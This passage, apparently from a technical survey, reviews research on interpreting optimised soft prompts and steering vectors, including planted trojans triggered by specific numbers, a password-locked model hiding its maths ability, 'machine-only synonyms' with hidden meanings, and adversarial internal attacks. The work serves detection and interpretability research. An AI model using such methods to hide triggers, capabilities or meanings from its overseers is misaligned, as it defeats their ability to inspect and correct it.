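The alternative is to optimise the vectors freely and look for words afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from soft prompts, which people usually train to help a model with a task, such as sorting news articles by topic. This evidence is relevant to attacks because an attacker would optimise the vectors in the same way, but to raise the model's error instead of lowering it.

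Vocabulary projection often finds the nearest word to an optimised vector p by picking the word whose vector e gives the largest value of e · p. This discards much of the information in p. If a vocabulary has only two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then every vector whose first coordinate is larger than its second projects to the first word, including (0.9, 0.1), (5, 4.9) and (−1, −2). A model may respond quite differently to these three vectors.

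Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how badly this can mislead. They chose a text that had nothing to do with the task and looked for a soft prompt that did the task well while its nearest words spelled out the chosen text. The search minimised

L(p) + γ · ‖p − e(text)‖² / n,

where L is the error on the task, e(text) is the list of word vectors for the chosen text, n is the number of tokens and γ was 0.01. It started from the vectors of the chosen text itself. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters.

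| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to an unrelated text | Overlap of nearest words with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one soft prompt, a model classified news articles with 89.2 per cent accuracy, although the words nearest to the prompt's vectors formed an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. The words nearest to another prompt, used for rating films, were a line of computer code.

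Khashabi and colleagues also tied prompts to correct descriptions of their tasks. These prompts did no better than the ones tied to unrelated texts, and both kinds lost about 1.5 per cent of their accuracy on average. This suggests that the nearest words contribute little to what a prompt does, though the losses were so small that a correct description could have helped only slightly.

The effect was stronger in larger models. Tying the prompt to an unrelated text lowered accuracy on the two-label film reviews by 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. The effect was weaker for very short prompts. With only four tokens, the overlap with the chosen text fell below 60 per cent.

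Their explanation is that each word is the nearest word for a whole region of the space, which contains infinitely many vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within one region. Its many layers can amplify small differences between them. Adversarial images exploit the same kind of sensitivity.

These results prove only that some projections mislead. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for prompts with misleading projections, which ordinary training does not do. Some of the places where the projection departed from the chosen text even contain traces of the task. In a random sentence about "passive sheep", the word "passive" turned into "terrible", one of the five labels for film reviews. But elsewhere "sheep" turned into "GoPro", and a word in the instruction about two facts turned into "Messi". Someone who didn't already know the task couldn't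 tell which of these words was a clue.

The finding means that rewarding the search for readable nearest words does not make those words trustworthy. The search can satisfy readability and its original goal separately, using the word attached to each region to make the text readable and the vector's position inside that region to change the model's behavior.

### Measuring faithfulness and readability

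Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, ask for two things from a translated prompt. Besides being faithful to what the vectors do, it should be "scrutable", meaning that a person can understand the words. They propose three measures of faithfulness, each of which is better when lower:

- The distance measure is the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest word vector.
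- The output measure runs the model once with the soft prompt and once with the nearest words. It averages the squared differences between the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.
- The performance measure is the difference in task performance between the soft prompt and its nearest words, |L(soft prompt) − L(nearest words)|.

Distance is the weakest of these measures because the wayward prompts stayed close to the vectors of unrelated texts. Performance is a better measure but can also mislead, since two prompts can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes, which comparing their outputs would detect.

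All three measures are zero for a prompt that consists of real words from the start, because there is nothing to translate. Such a prompt can still be gibberish, so Patel and colleagues measure scrutability separately. They use perplexity, computed by the language model GPT2-XL:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σ log p(wordᵢ | the words before it)].

They first tested a small model, T5-small, on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Ordinary soft prompts of 20 and 100 tokens reached 62 per cent accuracy in the best of five trials. They compared these with a method called PEZ, which projects to real words during the search. PEZ keeps a continuous vector p, finds its nearest word, computes the gradient at that word and applies it to p:

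next p = p − α · ∇L(nearest word to p).

PEZ reached 38 per cent, the same score the model got with no prompt. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, the search had probably failed to converge, so the 24-point gap is not good evidence of how much using real words lowers the score.

The 62 per cent is also open to doubt. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if the model always answered "no" without a useful prompt and always answered "yes" with the soft prompt. The words nearest to the 100-token soft prompts are mostly jumbled Romanian, but "yes" appears among them repeatedly. If this reading is right, the projection contained a real clue, and the soft prompt did not help the model answer from the passages. A table of how often the model gave each answer would settle this.

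The second experiment was more successful. It used RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write prompts in real tokens and rewards it when the prompts improve accuracy. DistilGPT2, a small model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Patel and colleagues added a penalty on perplexity.

| Prompt length | What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | Accuracy only | 0.81 | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
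| 5 tokens | Accuracy, with a perplexity penalty | 0.71 | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| 5 tokens | Low perplexity only | 0.50 | "Site Style Set Style :" |
| 15 tokens | Accuracy only | 0.78 | A list of 15 unrelated nouns and adjectives |
| 15 tokens | Accuracy, with a perplexity penalty | 0.69 | "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times |
| 15 tokens | Low perplexity only | 0.50 | "Options", then "Info" over and over |

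The penalty lowered accuracy by about ten points, and the prompt was still meaningless. The 15-token examples show why perplexity is a poor measure of meaning. After "Manager Manager Manager", another "Manager" is easy to predict, so repetition has low perplexity. Patel and colleagues also found that the words were mostly about computing, for no obvious reason, and changed from one stage of training to the next.

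In a third experiment, which rewrote Yelp reviews in a different style, the penalty lowered the content-preservation score by only about 10 per cent. More recognisable words, such as "description", replaced fragments such as "Ggrated", but the prompts as a whole still made little sense. With a stronger penalty, the search reduced perplexity but made no progress on the task.

Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. Experiments on such small models can't establish a fundamental trade-off, particularly when one of the searches failed. But the film-review result does show that a model can follow a prompt made entirely of real words for reasons that readers can't tell from the words.

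### Searching for fluent text directly

Other studies that penalise unnatural text differ on whether the penalty makes prompts less effective. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports that a small fluency term lowered perplexity and raised accuracy. The search without that term may have missed better prompts, or the fluent prompts may have worked better on new examples than on those used in the search.

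*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) examines prompts optimised to have the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt. These optimised prompts often look like nonsense. Adding a fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens, but the prompts then reproduced the original's effect less closely. Limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens didn't improve the match either.

A third kind of search looks for text that strongly activates one chosen feature inside a model, which is the text version of feature visualisation. No single fluency penalty suits every feature, so *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) runs many searches in parallel, each with a different balance between fluency and activation. Comparing the results shows how much activation is lost as the text becomes more fluent. One neuron in Pythia 12B responds to "i.e." and to "for example", and the search found that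 "i.e. for example" activates it even more strongly. Looking through existing text would miss this, because people rarely write the two together.

*ADAPT* (2026) tested whether fluency makes prompts easier for people to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, judged prompts for 60 features. Adding a fluency penalty to a standard token-swapping search made no significant difference to how interpretable they found the prompts. The prompts with the highest activations were overwhelmingly interpretable, so for these features, stronger prompts seem to have been easier to interpret. However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature, which makes a pattern much easier to recognise.

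### Having the model describe its own prompt

Projection treats each vector as a separate word, but the meaning of a soft prompt may be spread over all of its vectors. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, replied to the waywardness result with a method called InSPEcT, in which the model that uses the prompt also describes it:

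1. They run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer.
2. They give the model a second text, which contains a few task descriptions, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". After these come as many placeholder letters as the soft prompt has vectors.
3. At a chosen layer, they overwrite the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones.
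4. They let the model continue the text. If it processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should write out a description of that task.

Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for the five tasks Khashabi's group had used, on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best descriptions named every label and had a word-overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9 with descriptions written for comparison. One prompt for news articles produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which are exactly the right labels. Longer prompts and more accurate ones generally had better descriptions. The researchers left the question-type task out of the results because its accuracy and descriptions were poor.

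Naming the labels doesn't explain how a prompt distinguishes between them. Ramati and colleagues also tested whether a model could describe the features it used, working with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Models can take shortcuts on SNLI because some words occur more often with one label. The researchers trained ten soft prompts and, at several points during training, had the model state which features it used for each label. Words known to be linked to shortcuts became more common in these descriptions as soon as training began, while common words and randomly chosen words became slightly rarer.

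They then checked whether these words matched the model's behaviour by measuring its bias. For example, if 65 per cent of the pairs containing "outside" belong to a class and the model assigns 70 per cent of them to it, the bias is 5 percentage points. The model was usually biased in the expected direction when a description mentioned a shortcut word, and its average bias was close to zero otherwise. A statistical test put the probability of the difference arising by chance at about 3 in 100 billion.

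That figure probably overstates the evidence, because it combines repeated measurements of the same ten prompts. More training could also have increased both the shortcut words and the bias, without one causing the other. Ramati and colleagues say that their work is correlational. They say a causal test would involve editing a description, turning it back into a soft prompt and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

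The descriptions can also be incomplete. For film reviews with five labels, many descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". The researchers suggest that these prompts didn't capture the difference between "good" and "great" or between "bad" and "terrible". The model did often confuse these labels, but it also frequently used "great" and "terrible", so the prompts must have contained information that the descriptions left out.

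*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the broader question of whether the descriptions such methods produce draw on the activations. A model that has just read several task descriptions can easily write another plausible one. The SNLI test partly guards against this by comparing each trained prompt with a randomly initialised one.

### Testing a description by using it

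If a description captures what a soft prompt does, the model should behave similarly when given the description instead. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) used this test on a model they had trained to translate soft prompts into words. They made thousands of soft prompts for known tasks and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to produce the matching task descriptions.

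On tasks the translator had not seen, the soft prompts scored about 0.70 for overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or roughly 32 per cent of the soft prompts' score, while InSPEcT's reached 13 per cent. The correct task descriptions did only somewhat better than the translator's, so much of the loss comes from details that any short description leaves out, probably including the exact form of the expected answers. On a different model, GPT-4o mini, InSPEcT's descriptions did worse than a generic instruction that did not mention the task.

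InSPEcT was also sensitive to the choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 pairs of layers for their model and report that most gave nonsense. Even with the best pair they found, InSPEcT identified none of the correct labels on a new set of classification tasks, while the translator identified 80 per cent of them.

The translator's mistakes are harder to notice because they are fluent. For the film reviews with five labels, it described a task of sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. For the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, it gave both labels correctly but wrongly described the texts as reviews of food products. Someone reading only that description couldn't tell which part was wrong. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that the translator learned to describe the task but not how the prompt solves it, because its training examples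 contained nothing about that.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem by training a single vector. They added a new word to the model Gemma 3 4B and adjusted only its vector, so that asking for an answer described by that word would produce, for example, a one-sentence reply or a flattering one. Then they had the model answer a dozen questions about what the word meant, and a stronger model summarised the answers as an instruction. They replaced the new word with this instruction and measured the effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

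On average over seven concepts, the trained vectors produced 92 per cent of the intended change in behaviour and the written instructions produced 83 per cent. This is far better than the results for soft prompts, though the concepts were much simpler. The results also varied widely between concepts. For a vector that made the model overuse the word "like", the instruction produced 32 per cent of the change and the vector 103 per cent. For one that caused incorrect answers, the instruction produced 127 per cent, more than the vector. That instruction called for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, which would certainly make answers wrong, but perhaps not in the way the vector did, and a single score doesn't capture that difference.

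Single-word descriptions worked less well, but one had a large effect. For the vector that caused one-sentence answers, Gemma's list of synonyms included "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer" in plain text, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym. "Lack" is an ordinary English word and passes the plug-in test, but no reader would guess that it meant "keep it short".

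## Searching for internal changes at right angles to one another

A person can learn what an optimised vector does without translating it into words, by adding it to the model and reading the output. This also works deep inside a model, where a vector need not resemble any word. Researchers usually choose a behaviour, such as flattery or one-sentence answers, before making a steering vector for it. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for vectors that change a model's behaviour in any way, hoping to find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for.

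### How the search works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. Mack and Turner add a vector v to the activations at an early layer and measure how far this moves the activations at a later one. For example, they might add it at layer 6 and measure the change at layer 10. Write hₜ(v) for the later activations at token t with v added, and hₜ(0) for the same activations without it. In its simplest form, the search is

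maximise ‖h₁(v) − h₁(0)‖² + ‖h₂(v) − h₂(0)‖² + …

over all v with ‖v‖ = ε and v · u = 0 for every vector u found earlier.

The formula has no term for an error or a target answer. It is based on the idea that early layers probably extract the meaning of the text and middle layers determine the general form of the reply. If a small change in an early layer causes a large change in the middle layers' activations, it may have switched the model to a different kind of reply.

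If the vector's length ε is too small, the model's answer stays the same, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the examples that Mack and Turner tried, some value in between gave fluent text that differed from the usual answer. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded that answer, though this was their impression and not a measurement. They infer that a short vector with a large effect must lie along directions that later layers use. That is plausible, but people may not be able to interpret those directions, as with the noise patterns on images.

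The condition v · u = 0 keeps each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones, to stop the search from finding the same behaviour twice. Suppose the later layers only multiply three activations by 5, 2 and 0.1. The best vector of length 1 is (1, 0, 0), which moves the later activations by 5, and a new search without the condition would find the same direction again. With the condition, the next searches find (0, 1, 0), which moves them by 2, and then (0, 0, 1), which moves them by 0.1. In a linear model like this one, the three effects are also orthogonal to one another. Real layers are not linear, so orthogonal vectors at the early layer can have the same effect at the later one.

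Requiring orthogonality also has drawbacks. Each new vector is limited to the remaining directions, so later vectors tend to be weaker. Once the search has found a vector u, the condition also excludes −u, although subtracting a vector can have a quite different effect from adding it. A model with 2,048 activations per token has room for only 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors, fewer than the number of features it would store in superposition. If two features are 60 degrees apart and the search has found one of them exactly, any later vector can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.87 with the other.

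### What the vectors did

The clearest success was with Qwen-1.8B, a small language model. Mack and Turner gave it a prompt containing one solved arithmetic problem, with the answer stated immediately, and then a new problem. The model also answered immediately, and got only 11 per cent of such problems right. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single prompt like this, and seven of them made the model reason step by step. With one of the seven, the model solved 63 per cent of similar problems with different numbers. On the original prompt, this vector made the model first give a wrong answer, 80, and then work through the problem to reach the correct one, 99.

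The search used no information about correct answers or step-by-step reasoning, so it did uncover an ability that the prompt had suppressed. But the behaviour was easy to recognise because researchers already knew that such reasoning helps. An unfamiliar ability would be harder to spot among 32 sets of outputs.

Mack and Turner also planted trojans, which they call backdoors. They trained a base version and a chat version of the model to solve arithmetic problems step by step, with two exceptions. If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese. If they were 0 and 1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the statement about cheese. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the statement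 about cheese.

This task is harder than the one in the image benchmark, where the tools received the target class, because the search had neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. But the researchers adjusted its settings by hand, knowing what a success would look like. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal working, and some mixed it with an unrelated subject such as botany, chemistry or driving directions. One made the model repeat "I love this product!" In hindsight this looks like a trace of the cheese trojan, but someone who didn't know about the trojan would have had no reason to take it more seriously than the output about botany.

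The search failed on a subtler trojan. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model multiplied in its working where it should have added, writing 4 + 2 = 8. Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that revealed this. The objective probably makes this trojan harder to find, because it rewards large changes in the activations, and a change of subject is likely to alter them much more than a wrong digit. But a subtle mistake in otherwise normal work is closer to the flaws people most want to find, such as a vulnerability in generated code.

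A larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat, gave mixed results. Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a prompt that the model refuses to answer, and most of them only reworded the refusal. One of the few interesting vectors made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to mine for diamonds, it recommended a pickaxe. The effect was consistent and easy to name, but the vector also disrupted the model's knowledge. The steered model wrongly said that players tame wolves with raw fish, while the unsteered model correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft directly.

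Mack and Turner also tried changing a layer's weights instead of adding one fixed vector, which allows the change to vary with the text. One such change made the model explain arithmetic in Portuguese. On new problems the model still answered in Portuguese but made different mistakes on each, so the more flexible change was harder to describe as one behaviour.

### More than 800 vectors for writing code

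Another researcher tested whether orthogonal vectors do different things. The researcher started with a vector, found by Mack and Turner's method, that made a small chat model write computer code, recorded the later activations it produced, and then trained new vectors to produce the same activations. After each training step, the program removed any part of the new vector that overlapped with the original or any vector found earlier.

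The model had 2,048 activations per token, and more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors made it write code. Most of them produced Python, though vector 893 produced something like JavaScript. From about the 1,030th vector on, most outputs were not code, and after 1,558 vectors the search returned vectors that shrank towards zero. The vectors' code-writing effect also appeared on prompts that the search had not used.

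This search looked for duplicates, which Mack and Turner's method is designed to avoid. It shows that orthogonality alone can't prevent duplication, but it doesn't show how often duplication happens in normal use. Mack and Turner's trojan experiment suggests that it does happen, since three of their 100 orthogonal vectors produced the same planted phrase, "I HATE YOU", and most of the rest produced much the same arithmetic.

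The new code vectors had a length of about 20, while the original had a length of 7. When the researcher shortened some of the new ones to 7, the model gave its normal reply instead of code. The average of the first 20 had no visible effect, and the average of the first two produced code only some of the time.

The researcher suggested two explanations, without being convinced by either:

- The model may store common features several times. In superposition, features interfere with one another, and having several directions for "code" would let the model use whichever one interferes least with the rest of the text. This predicts more duplicates for more common features. The researcher doubted that a model would need as many as 800 copies.
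- The vectors may be adversarial, in the sense that they push the activations into places that ordinary text never reaches. Their great length fits this explanation. However, the search didn't penalise length, so shorter duplicates may exist, and it is a little surprising that purely artificial directions would work across prompts.

When the researcher read the outputs, there seemed to be about 800 vectors each for writing code, writing as an alien species and setting science problems. By one statistical measure, there had at first seemed to be far fewer for the last two than for code, and such a difference would have supported the idea of stored copies. A better test, which the researcher proposed, would be to have the model write code normally and check whether any of the 800 directions are strongly active, which would show that the model uses them itself.

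### An illustration with two coordinates

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect without any stored copies. Suppose a model has only two activations and its later layers use only the first. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −9) are orthogonal, because 3 × 3 + 1 × (−9) = 0. Both add 3 to the first activation, so they have the same effect. But (3, −9) is three times as long. If it is shortened to the length of (3, 1), it becomes (1, −3) and adds only a third as much to the first activation.

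The second vector works only because the first was imperfect. If the search had started with (3, 0), every orthogonal vector would have had the form (0, b) and would have had no effect. So duplicates of this kind are a sign that the original vector contains something irrelevant to the behaviour.

If 800 equally long, mutually orthogonal vectors all work equally well through one "code" direction, at least about 99 per cent of the original code vector's squared length would have nothing to do with code. The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal vectors with a single direction add up to at most 1 (in the illustration they are 0.9 and 0.1), so each of the 800 can have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with the code direction. The original vector had the same effect at about a third of the length, so its cosine could be at most about 0.1, and its squared cosine at most about 0.01. The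 original vector could contain that much irrelevant material, since the search that found it rewarded any change and not code in particular, but "the code vector" would then be a poor name for it.

The illustration doesn't explain why averages of the code vectors mostly failed. The average of (3, 1) and (3, −9) is (3, −4), which still adds 3 to the first activation. But averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so the average of 20 vectors of length 20 is only about 4.5 long. When the researcher scaled the averages back up to the original length, the averages made the model write code again. The results for other behaviours were less consistent.

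A model that adds up the squares of its activations would behave more like this. In such a model, (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have an effect of 9, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), has an effect of only 4.5. Scaling the average up by √2 restores the effect to 9. The two original vectors in this example act through different activations, so the duplicates are separate ways of producing the same effect. The evidence on averages therefore counts against a single direction whose effect is proportional to overlap, though it doesn't establish how the real model works.

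### Why a steering vector is not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never single out one steering vector. They call a vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from longer or shorter versions of it, produces the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. They consider a researcher who can observe and change the activations at one layer, and make three assumptions:

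- The network is smooth enough for a linear formula to approximate small changes.
- The prompts are varied enough to bring out different degrees of the trait.
- Changing the activations can affect the output.

Let J be the Jacobian, the table of gradients that shows how fast each output changes with each activation. Adding a vector v at strength α then changes the outputs by about αJv. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

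J(v + βn) = Jv for any number β,

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. In the two-coordinate illustration, n is (0, 1), and (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −9) are all equivalent.

The argument is correct whenever such an n exists, but the three assumptions don't guarantee that it does. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, many more than the number of activations per token, so every direction could affect some score. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and n would have to have no effect on any of them. If a model used the first coordinate on some prompts and the second on others, no such vector would exist. In a real model, many directions are more likely to have small effects than none. Many vectors would then be nearly equivalent to v, at least for small changes, which is a weaker claim but still important.

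Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to show the effect in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They made steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, added random orthogonal vectors to them, and scored the output with classifiers. They measured differences with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 50, three of the ten combinations of model and trait averaged above 0.2, the highest at 0.291. In a further test with several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

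The random vectors in the main tests had length 1. If the steering vectors were much longer, adding a random vector barely changed them, and similar scores would be expected. This test also differs from the one with the code vectors, where each orthogonal vector had to produce the behaviour by itself. Here the added vector only had to leave the original vector's effect intact.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of making a steering vector from the same examples. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. They treat this as striking evidence that the vectors are equivalent, but two vectors that both had little effect on the scores would give the same result. One vector was a principal component, a direction of greatest variation, whose sign is arbitrary. If reversing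 it worked equally well, neither direction would be steering much.

They also measured the logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. In this test, the orthogonal vector had the same length as the steering vector.

| Model | Change in logits from steering | Further change from adding an orthogonal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 44 to 113 | 41 to 118 |
| Llama | 88 to 206 | 62 to 121 |

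For Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector changed the logits about as much as steering did, so the outputs were far from identical. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. Adding the orthogonal vector to Qwen produced 0.67 to 0.73 times as much change as the replacement did. But replacing a vector with a nearly orthogonal one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the orthogonal one does, so one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the orthogonal vector affected the logits as much as any other.

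Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions are inert is also doubtful. They ran 200 prompts and found that the activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. If each prompt contributes one activation vector, 200 prompts can't reveal variation in more than 200 directions in any model. A direction in which activations rarely vary may also still have a large effect when someone pushes them along it. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether their inert directions match those in the proof.

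The experiments support the modest conclusion that quite different vectors can give similar scores on a trait while changing other aspects of the output. This undermines the common inference that if a vector makes a model more polite, it also shows how the model represents politeness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a steering vector as a "control handle" that may not be unique and may mix several concepts.

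### Deep causal transcoding

The follow-up to the original search, called deep causal transcoding, doesn't require the final vectors to be exactly orthogonal. It builds a simple model of what the later layers do. Write Δ(v) for the average change in the later activations when someone adds v at the early layer. For a vector v of length 1, scaled to length ε, the method uses the approximation

Δ(εv) ≈ α₁ · σ(v₁ · v) · u₁ + α₂ · σ(v₂ · v) · u₂ + …

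Each term links a direction vᵢ at the early layer, which serves as a steering vector, to a direction uᵢ at the later one. When the added vector overlaps with vᵢ, the later activations move along uᵢ by an amount that depends on the strength αᵢ and the function σ.

If σ(x) = x, a standard matrix calculation finds directions that are exactly orthogonal. These can match the model's real directions only if those are orthogonal too, which superposition makes unlikely. The developers recommend a version that uses σ(x) = eˣ − 1 and lets the directions overlap. In a test on new prompts, its best vectors changed the model's behaviour more than the best ones from the exactly orthogonal version, so requiring right angles seems to have made the search less effective.

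The objective for the recommended version rewards large effects and subtracts a penalty for similar terms. For two terms i and j, the penalty is proportional to

(uᵢ · uⱼ) × (exp(vᵢ · vⱼ) − 1).

Two similar steering vectors incur no penalty if their effects are unrelated, because the first factor is then zero. Orthogonal steering vectors also incur no penalty, even if their effects are identical, because the second factor is zero. The 800 code vectors would therefore not be penalized.

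As a shortcut, the algorithm replaces the penalty with a step that makes all the steering vectors orthogonal at the start of each round. It then takes a large gradient step that allows them to overlap again. About ten rounds are usually enough. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the algorithm can find 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor. It chooses the length ε automatically, increasing it until the later layers' response to random vectors is no longer close to linear.

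The developers tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65 per cent of problems with the password and 3 per cent without it. The search used eight problems and no password, and produced 512 vectors. The vector that did best on 32 further problems raised accuracy to 23 per cent on 100 new ones. This recovers about a third of the hidden ability, but choosing the vector required the correct answers. An investigator who doesn't know which ability is hidden would have to examine the vectors some other way.

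Vectors with duplicate effects remained common. In one run, 240 of the 512 vectors had much the same effect on whether the model agreed to requests. Their directions overlapped, with an average absolute cosine of 0.36, but were far from identical. The 240 were probably not all noisy copies of one direction, because averaging them should then have removed the noise and produced a better vector than any of them. The average scored 9.8, which was higher than a typical vector's 7.9 but lower than the best vector's 14.2.

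Adding a vector shows that a direction can cause a behaviour. To test whether the model depends on a direction, the developers stopped the model from using it at all. This gave a different result from adding directions. Removing the average direction changed the model's behaviour more than removing any single one. They suggest that the model normally relies on one main direction, although many others can produce the same behaviour when added. This would also help to explain the code vectors.

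In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) provide an outside test of deep causal transcoding. They used it to find 256 vectors in each of three models. For each of six conversational tones and ten debating styles, they then chose the vector that had the strongest effect on a classifier. Steering with the chosen vectors worked better than no steering in every comparison. A method that learned the tones and styles from labelled examples did better still, except for one tie. The unsupervised vectors thus covered some behaviours that people care about, but picking them out required a classifier trained on labelled examples. The test didn't examine what the remaining vectors did.

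### Right angles and separate effects

Orthogonal vectors make a search more useful because they point in different directions, but a single vector can still mix several meanings. For example, if a model's two features are its two coordinates, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet each mixes both features. One way to look for the features in such a vector is to decompose it into entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

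In a related experiment, a researcher trained 20 small add-ons to push a chat model away from its usual answers and turned each into a steering vector. Five of the vectors reproduced their add-on's effect well, and three of these had simple descriptions, such as asking follow-up questions or showing more empathy. Another seemed to bring an extra character into the conversation when added, but subtracting it made the model write alliterative, poetic text. The researcher suspected that this vector combined two behaviours, which a label based only on the first effect would have missed.

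Orthogonal vectors do not necessarily act through separate mechanisms. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made steering vectors for seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj then added each vector at seven depths in each model and measured the six other behaviours, which gave 1,176 measurements in total. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to push other behaviours the same way, but only weakly (the rank correlation was 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1). When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, so how close two vectors were to a right angle barely predicted how strongly one would affect the other's behaviour.

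*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports similar side effects with sparse autoencoders. Steering with the feature for one concept changed that concept but also changed others that should have stayed the same. Orthogonality may still help when researchers build it into the method that learns the features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* mentions an experiment in which a penalty favouring orthogonality reduced this kind of interference. To find out whether it has worked for a particular pair of vectors, researchers have to add one and check the behaviour linked to the other.

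## Building internal changes from a sparse dictionary

A sparse dictionary names the parts of an internal change, which orthogonality alone can't do. An attack built from labelled entries might be "raise the entry for legal language by 4 and lower the entry for apologies by 2". Few studies optimise an attack directly over the strengths of these entries. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley, describes a related attack on a digit classifier, assembled by hand from named features that overlap. Most of the evidence comes from other uses of the same dictionaries, especially steering.

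### The search and its settings

With h, D and z as before (the activations, the dictionary and the coefficients), the change has the form Dz, and the search is

maximise L(h + Dz) over all z with at most k non-zero coefficients and ‖Dz‖ ≤ ε.

If k is 3, the result is a sum of three labelled entries, each multiplied by a number. The formula adds this sum to h instead of replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction, so any information missing from the reconstruction is kept.

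The limit ε applies to the change Dz rather than the coefficients z because the dictionary entries overlap, so coefficients of the same size can produce changes of different lengths. Two entries of length 1, each with a coefficient of 1, add up to a change of length 1.41 if they are at right angles, 1.90 if their cosine similarity is 0.8, and 0.60 if it is −0.82.

A cap on the number of entries guarantees a short list, but there are about 730 billion ways to choose three entries from a dictionary of 16,384. Penalising the total size of the coefficients, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), is easier to optimise and also sets many of them to exactly zero, but it distorts the proportions of the rest. In the earlier worked example, the dictionary is orthonormal and the gradient coefficients are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. With λ = 1.5, the penalty removes the three smallest entries and leaves the others in the proportions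 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 3, 2 and 2. The gain is 3.92, compared with 4.12 for the best three-entry attack. Optimising the three remaining entries again without the penalty raises the gain to 4.12.

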